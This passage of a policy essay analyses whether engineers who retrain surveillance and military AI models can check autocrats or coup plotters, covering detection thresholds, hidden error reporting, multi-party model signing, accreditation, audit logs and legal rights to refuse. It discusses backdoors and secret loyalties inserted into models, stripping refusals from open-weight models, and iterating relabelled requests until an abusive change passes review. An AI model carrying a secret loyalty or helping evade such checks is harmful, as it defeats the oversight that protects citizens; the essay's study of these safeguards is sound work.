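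The gain would be smaller if the ruler had other ways of finding out about a plot. Carrozza and colleagues note that control in China also depends on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations. Even if an engineer hid soldiers' meetings from the surveillance system, a neighbour could still report them.

Paine also counts an army as disloyal when it stands aside during a popular uprising, which seems closer to what engineers could do. But an uprising may be over in a week, long before an unmaintained model loses much accuracy, so the engineers would have to stop work months in advance to help the uprising.

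### Errors that nobody reports

The engineers may have more influence over what the ruler knows than power to stop the system. Somebody has to decide how suspicious a person must look before the software alerts the police. The police chase many innocent people if that threshold is low and miss more real opponents if it is high. Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* and argue that better software can't remove it.

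Because active opponents are rare, even an accurate system can flag mostly innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It catches nearly all of the ten but also flags about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is correct. False alarms are a much less serious problem when the police already know whom they want and the cameras only have to find that person.

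Governments may swing between the two settings, tightening control before a sensitive event and loosening it when people get angry. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "threshold whiplash". Their main example is China's Covid health code, which gave each person a green, yellow or red status. A red code could keep someone at home. In 2022, local officials in Henan reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings.

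That was an abuse by officials who had access to the system. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that officials may also distort the picture by reporting too few incidents when the leadership wants stability and too many when it wants vigilance, and that vendors exaggerate how reliable their products are. They don't discuss a captured retraining team, but its members would have similar motives and would know better than anyone how to make the system's performance figures look better than they are.

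Suppose a low threshold flags 10,000 innocent people and nine of the ten opponents, while a higher one flags 1,000 innocent people and five opponents. The ruler complains that the police are wasting their time, so the engineers raise the threshold and correctly report that false alarms have fallen by 90%, which the police can confirm. Nobody sees that the number of missed opponents has risen from one to five, because people the software misses don't appear on any list.

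Generous pay, like threats, makes engineers less willing to report bad news. If an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that reporting it will get him dismissed, and his job is worth nine units to him, his expected loss from telling the truth is 1.8 units. If the job were worth only one unit, the expected loss would be 0.2. So the private rewards that secure obedience can also discourage engineers from reporting problems, and a loyal team may give the ruler a worse system than a team that was free to criticise it.

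If the ruler's engineers hide how many opponents the system misses, he will think the opposition is weaker than it is and won't prepare for it. This could hurt him in the way McMahon and Slantchev describe. The engineers may not want to harm him, but a team that wanted to protect the opposition could make the same change to the threshold and send him the same report, so he couldn't tell from the report which kind of team he had.

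The ruler could employ a second group of testers and reward them for every fault they found in the system. They might, for instance, send actors through the metro and count how many the cameras missed. But he would have to vet the testers too, and actors may not behave like opponents who are trying to hide.

### A faction with no time to recruit

A ruler in office can spend years choosing engineers, paying them and training their replacements. A faction that wants to seize power has to recruit in secret, which is easier if the retraining team is small. If each engineer it approaches independently has a 10% chance of reporting the plot, the chance that 11 engineers all stay silent is 0.9¹¹, or 31%. If the faction needs only two engineers, the chance is 81%.

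A faction also can't pay until it has won. If an engineer gives the plot a 20% chance of success, a promise of nine units is worth only 1.8 to him. The faction would have to promise 45 to match the nine he already receives, and more to make up for the risk of punishment if the plot fails. He might also doubt the promise, because the new ruler could drop him once his help was no longer needed.

But the faction may not need any retraining during the coup. If it captures the system intact, the installed model will work well enough for the few days that matter. It would need the passwords and someone who could operate the software. An engineer could hinder the plotters by cancelling their access, but refusing to retrain the model would make no difference yet. Retraining would matter sooner if the faction wanted drones to recognise the government's own vehicles, which the old model might never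 have learned to treat as targets. At the speeds claimed by suppliers of the US Navy's mine-hunting project, such a change would take about a week or two, and the coup might be over by then.

The engineers' bargaining position improves in the months after a successful coup. The new ruler doesn't know whom he can trust and has no trained reserves, so replacing the team may take him 24 weeks when it would have taken the old ruler 12. If the army's models become inadequate after eight weeks without the team, the old ruler would have gone four weeks without adequate models, and the new one would go 16. The new ruler may also have enemies at home and abroad who want to attack before he is secure.

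The ruler would probably offer the engineers their old jobs, perhaps with an amnesty, and they would have good reason to accept. If they wanted to set conditions, this would be the time, because a year later he could have screened new candidates and had the engineers train their own replacements.

### Refusing to shoot and refusing to retrain

Reluctance to obey has limited rulers before, most famously among soldiers. In Petrograd in February 1917, troops who had fired on demonstrators one day mutinied the next, and the tsar abdicated within a week. Soldiers in that position can see the people they are about to shoot, and some may have relatives in the crowd. An engineer maintaining a targeting system may be less reluctant, because they see a table of error rates rather than the people being targeted.

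Distance seems to make obedience easier. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the early 1960s, 65% of participants gave what they thought was the strongest electric shock to a man in another room, but only 30% did so when they had to press his hand onto a metal plate. These were short experiments with strangers, and nobody has run a comparable test on engineers. But someone who would never shoot a demonstrator might improve the software that leads police to the demonstrator's home, telling himself that an officer will make the final decision.

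When soldiers refuse to fire, the crowd sees it, nearby units hear about it and may join them, and the ruler can't hide it. If 11 engineers stop work in an office, people outside may not find out. The cameras stay up, and people who believe the cameras can recognise them will go on behaving as if they could. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that much of the power of such systems comes from this belief, which they call "the panopticon bluff". Engineers could therefore weaken the ruler more by saying publicly that the software misses a third of the people it looks for than by quietly refusing to retrain it, though speaking out would make them easy to identify.

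An engineers' refusal also takes effect more slowly than a refusal by soldiers to fire, which prevents the shooting that day. If engineers refuse to retrain a model, the old one still works for weeks or years, so they can't stop a massacre planned for tomorrow. The delay gives them time to talk to one another and look for evidence of what their work is doing, but it also gives the ruler time to find replacements.

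An officer who refuses an order is in a difficult legal position, even in a democracy. *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* (Maurer 2025) describes how unclear American law is when a senior commander defies an apparently lawful order to use force at home in a way that might violate constitutional liberties. A civilian engineer can often avoid defying an order by resigning, or by saying that the new version needs another month of tests.

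Surveillance may shift some decisions from soldiers to engineers. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it could put pressure on the government. If police arrested the organisers at home, no crowd would gather and no soldier would have to choose whether to fire on it. Engineers would then be among those whose refusal could still matter, but they are further from the victims and their refusal takes effect more slowly.

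Iran's experience suggests that automated surveillance has not yet freed rulers from needing people who are willing to shoot. The government installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but these didn't prevent huge protests in all 31 provinces in January 2026. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* attributes the regime's survival to extreme violence, using live ammunition and foreign militias. Foreign fighters were less likely to have relatives in the crowd. For the same reason, a ruler who doubted his own engineers could hire foreign contractors who had never visited the country and couldn't read its newspapers.

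## Could laws and institutions make the team a real check?

A ruler who controls the courts can threaten his engineers or replace them with foreigners. A state that still has independent courts and a working legislature could make both harder by writing rules before anyone tries to misuse the cameras or drones. Those rules would have to obstruct a would-be autocrat without crippling an honest government at war.

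Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends many such rules. It covers AI far more capable than a truck recogniser, but several of its proposals also suit a retraining team. It says that a powerful leader could remove many of these rules on the way to seizing power, but that they should still help. This is partly because no one person can remove all of them, and partly because a leader who never sees a clear opportunity may never consider a coup.

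### Approval by bodies with different masters

An ordinary two-person rule protects a ruler from his engineers, because both people work for him. It can protect the public from the ruler only if one of the two is somebody he can't dismiss. For example, the defence ministry could hold one signing key, an inspector chosen by the legislature a second, and a court a third. Each drone or server would accept a new model only if two of the three had signed it.

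The ministry will presumably sign whatever the leader wants, so the protection comes from the inspector and the court. Suppose each of those two has a 10% chance of approving an abusive change, and each of the three bodies cannot respond in one week out of 20. If the law required the ministry's and the inspector's signatures, an abusive change would pass 10% of the time, and legitimate updates would stall in about 10% of weeks. If any two of the three signatures were enough, updates would stall in less than 1% of weeks, but an abusive change would pass 19% of the time, because the leader could try both the inspector and the court.

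A refusal to sign a new model leaves the old one running. Refusing could stop a leader from training drones to attack ambulances, but it wouldn't stop a police clerk from adding opposition politicians to a watchlist, which needs no new model. The state would need a separate rule for adding names. For instance, police could add a suspected kidnapper at once, but the entry would expire after 48 hours unless a judge confirmed it.

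Approved models could also expire, as website security certificates do. If the outside bodies refused to renew a model, the device would stop using it. This would give those bodies more power than the engineers, who can only let a model go out of date. But an enemy could disable the drones' recognition software by preventing those bodies from using their keys.

A determined leader would probably start by replacing the inspector or declaring an emergency. He could also bypass the signatures, since a technician with access to the city's servers would need only an afternoon to change the keys they accept. Changing the keys on thousands of drones would take longer, but an army that loses drones quickly could order new ones with different keys. Both methods require technicians to knowingly break the law, and some of them might reveal it.

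### What the US accreditation programme tests

NGA, the US imagery agency, has run an accreditation programme for vision models since 2024. Frank Whitworth, then its director, said a wrong identification might lead to an apology on behalf of the nation, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024).

The examiners look at how developers build and test a model, and at how robust those methods are (NGA, 2024). The criteria cover accuracy, reliability and security compliance (MeriTalk, 2025). NGA also designed a standard model card, a document that typically explains what a model is for, what data went into it and how well it performs. It is unclear from the public descriptions whether examiners search for backdoors.

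Whitworth (2025) announced in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* that NGA had accredited two models by May 2025. NGA's own Maven programme used one, and another intelligence organisation had developed the other. He invited other developers to apply.

NGA can refuse to accredit a model, but it isn't clear that a refusal keeps the model out of use. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* describes accreditation as a possible advantage in competing for contracts, which suggests firms can still compete without it.

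NGA also judges its own work, since it manages the development of Maven's models. When NGA named Mark Munsell chief AI officer, it made him responsible for the accreditation programme while he continued to run its data and digital innovation directorate. Someone in that position could catch an honest mistake but would find it awkward to reject his own agency's best-known system. NGA belongs to the Defense Department, so his superiors answer to the president. To restrain a president, an accreditor would need the power to block installation and a head whom the president couldn't remove.

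SpaceNews reported in May 2026 that NGA was inviting companies into a "90-day process". The 90 days may be the length of the campaign, not the time NGA needs for each model. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) gives 21 July as the closing date. A 90-day campaign ending then would have begun on 22 April, shortly before NGA's deputy director promoted it in a speech on 3 May.

NGA's leaders want faster approvals. Whitworth promised to make accreditation "swift and repeatable", unlike the "onerous" security approval that government software needs. He also described GAMBLER, a field system that lets soldiers train a model for their own needs in hours or days instead of months. A new NGA office will take more risk to buy technology sooner, according to Via Satellite's *Enabled by AI, NGA Director Focused on Mission, Transformation, and Workforce* (2026).

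### Ninety days against a new coat of paint

Suppose every new version of a drone's model needed 90 days of outside approval, and the enemy changed its camouflage every four weeks. Even if the engineers submitted a new version the day each pattern appeared, three more would appear before the drones received it. The installed model would be three patterns behind for 22 days of every 28 and four behind for the other six.

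The table shows the average share of an always up-to-date model's detections that the drones would still make. As in the earlier examples, each unfamiliar pattern hides 10% or 30% of what the model could still find.

| Approval time | Each pattern hides 10% | Each pattern hides 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 99% | 98% |
| 7 days | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| 28 days | 90% | 70% |
| 90 days | 71% | 32% |

If commanders need at least 60% of the original detections, they could tolerate a 90-day approval process in the milder case but not in the harsher one. The table's figures also assume that the approvers can examine several versions at once. If they started reviewing each version only after finishing the last, detections would fall to 53% of the original level before each update arrived, even in the milder case.

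A city's face-recognition network loses accuracy so slowly that the same delay would make almost no difference. A constitutional state could therefore require strict approval for the system its police use on citizens, and keep the fast route for drones at the front. The delay would matter if protesters suddenly covered their faces, but outside approval would also be most useful then.

For the drones, the state could accredit the team's procedure once and let the team install new versions without waiting for approval. NGA's programme already concentrates on how developers build and test their models. But an engineer could add a backdoor after the examiners left. To reduce this risk, an outside body could examine a copy of each new version during its first four weeks of use, and the state could withdraw the version if the body objected. The army would lose no time, but a bad model could do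 harm for up to four weeks. A leader planning a coup might need only a few days, so drones inside the country should not receive new versions this way.

### Several suppliers

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers, and that no single person direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. If four companies each supplied a quarter of the drones, a backdoor in one company's model would affect only a quarter of the fleet. The main drawback is the extra work of retraining every company's model for each new pattern. The companies can do this at the same time, so the army needn't wait longer.

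A company has a harder time restraining the government by refusing work when other suppliers can replace it, as the Pentagon's replacement of Anthropic showed. If each of four companies had an independent 30% chance of refusing an abusive order, all four would refuse less than 1% of the time. Otherwise, the leader could give the work to a company that agreed.

A law that forbade every supplier to carry out certain kinds of order would help, because a company that refused one would no longer lose the contract to a more willing competitor. But a leader could repeal the law, or gradually award all the contracts to friends. Favoring friends would attract less attention than repeal, particularly if their bids were lower.

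### Records that a court can read

A state could also require the team to record every change to the model, along with the training data, the test results, the match threshold and the names of those who approved the change. Each entry would contain a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so an altered entry would no longer match the fingerprint stored in the next. A court or legislature would keep its own copy. Software can write most of the record, so keeping it would take hardly any time.

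A record doesn't stop anything by itself. A leader could classify it, cut the inspectors' funding or have the engineers install a model without recording it. Installing an unrecorded model would be harder if devices accepted only versions listed in the court's copy.

Legislators also have to understand what they read, and Forethought recommends building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. Their usual sources may not tell them much. In March 2026, NGA's deputy director, Brett Markham, told a House subcommittee that Maven had over 30,000 active users and had cut the time to detect objects of interest by as much as 80% in some cases (*National Security Space Programs*, 2026). His written testimony didn't mention accreditation or how often the models change. The hearing was about space programmes, and members may have learned more in classified briefings. But they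 couldn't have told from these figures alone whether anyone had changed what Maven looks for.

### A right to refuse

A legal right to refuse would let an engineer decline to make a change he reasonably believed was unlawful, and would bar his employer from punishing him before a judge had ruled. In the earlier bargaining example, the order was worth 30 units to the ruler, and the threat of prison let him enforce it for eight. If the law removed that threat, the engineers' obedience would cost him 40 units, and the ruler would drop the order unless he could replace them in time.

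The law could also slow replacement. If it protected the engineers' posts for 90 days while a judge considered the case, replacing them would take almost 25 weeks instead of 12. Drones that lose 10% of their detections every four weeks would then be inadequate for nearly five weeks. That would give the engineers real power, but a frightened or bribed engineer would have it too. A safer law would block only the disputed change until the judge ruled and let colleagues continue ordinary retraining. The government would still have to wait for the change it wanted, but the drones would keep working.

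Existing protections have gaps in the agencies where a retraining team might work. American law protects most federal employees who refuse an order to break the law, but the statute excludes the intelligence agencies, including the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). Separate rules protect intelligence staff who report wrongdoing through approved channels. A government can also stop an engineer from doing the job by revoking his security clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the substance of a decision to deny a clearance. A state that wanted its engineers to be able to refuse such orders would need to let an independent judge with access to secrets review clearance decisions.

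Whistleblowers on a small team are also easier to identify. If only two people knew about a hidden change and a newspaper described it, the leader would have two suspects, however strictly the law protected anonymous sources. Giving outside inspectors regular access would help, since the information could then have come from one of them.

### When no engineer is left

If AI agents do all the retraining, these employment protections cover no one. Only the agents, the company that supplies them, or whoever still signs the finished model could then refuse.

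Forethought proposes that AI systems that do research and development should refuse to help anyone evade security or insert a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. An agent retraining the drones would then refuse to teach them to ignore trucks with a certain mark on the roof. The rule matters more as agents build other agents, because a system with a secret loyalty could pass it on to every later version.

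A general instruction to obey the law might not be enough. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company trains its AI engineer to follow any legal instruction. Some human engineers want ethical limits too, but managers argue successfully that these would harm productivity. The system then complies with unethical but legal requests, which could include inserting secret loyalties. In another scenario, military robots must obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody has specified which comes first. A legislature could deal with both problems in advance by making secret loyalties a crime and requiring military AI to put the law first.

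The agent also has to recognise what it is doing. A leader could ask one agent to relabel some pictures and another to train on them, without telling either why. Forethought therefore recommends that auditors examine the model, its training data and its code, and that several independent groups try to make the model misbehave. It also recommends security strong enough to stop a company's own senior executives from accessing a version of the model without safeguards.

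Each of 11 engineers can decide separately whether to refuse, so a ruler has to deal with them one at a time. Copies of the same AI model will probably react similarly, so they may all refuse, but one successful change to the model could make them all obey. Anyone with a copy of the parameters can attempt that change. People have already removed the refusals from many open-weight models, and a ruler who runs such a model on his own servers can do the same.

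If the supplier keeps the model on its own computers, it can see at least some of the requests and stop serving a customer. Forethought counts "technically enforced terms of service" among the safeguards that a leader can't remove alone. Anthropic didn't have this power over the Pentagon's copies of Claude. Laws that require an AI to refuse unlawful orders would conflict with buying rules like the one Hegseth used against Anthropic, which can treat a model's possible refusals as a risk. The legislature would have to decide which prevails.

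### Rules that the next ruler inherits

A future autocrat could learn to use the safeguards himself. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models this danger in three stages. First, a state establishes its laws and oversight bodies. Next, under pressure to modernise, it decides how widely to use AI and how far to standardise the checks on it. Finally, a new leader, either a democrat or an autocrat, takes over.

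In the model, some actions are clearly allowed, some are clearly forbidden and others are open to dispute. The review procedure must either pass or flag each action, and Peterson calls the boundary between the two outcomes the "alignment surface". Stable, well-documented checks make blatant violations easier to detect, but they also make the boundary easier to learn. Once the checks deter blatant violations, reforms that make a system both easier to audit and more standardised can increase the danger, because an insider can find an abusive action that passes.

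Suppose a leader wants the city's cameras to pick out demonstrators. A category called "demonstrator" would fail the review, so his staff try other names, such as "person obstructing a pavement" and then "group carrying large objects". If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of passing, 20 attempts give him an 88% chance of success. If the law allows only three, his chance is 27%. The state could therefore limit repeated applications. It could also change the test pictures often and keep them secret, but secrecy would make it harder for honest engineers to correct their mistakes and would prevent the public from checking whether the tests were fair.

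Peterson doesn't oppose audits or standard procedures. His argument is theoretical and concerns language models that help officials make administrative decisions. It should apply less to software that recognises trucks than to cameras that look for "disorder", because the meaning of "disorder" depends more on who governs. He also expects a later democratic government to have trouble undoing the procedures it inherits, so an expansion meant for an emergency could outlast the emergency.

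Safeguards can fail under constitutional government even before a change of leader. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems in different countries, including Flock Safety's number-plate readers in the United States, British police vans with live face recognition, and Russia's Sfera. They found that both democracies and autocracies had features that help authoritarian practices, though in different combinations. They had expected these features to differ strongly between types of government. The features included gaps in regulation and users who ignored the procedures meant to keep a human in control.

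The comparison covers only six systems, chosen partly because enough public information existed about them, so it can't show how common these features are or that democracies misuse them as often. But it does complicate the case for dividing up control. Sania and colleagues found that centralised security systems often escape formal oversight, while fragmented ones spread responsibility so widely that it is hard to hold anyone accountable. With three approving bodies and four suppliers, each could assume that another had checked for backdoors. The law would have to make one named body responsible for each test.

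Sania and colleagues use the term "symbolic safeguards" for accountability procedures that nobody meaningfully enforces. A state could test for these by occasionally submitting a deliberately faulty model without warning the approvers. If they signed off on it, the state would learn, while it could still act, that their approval offered little protection.
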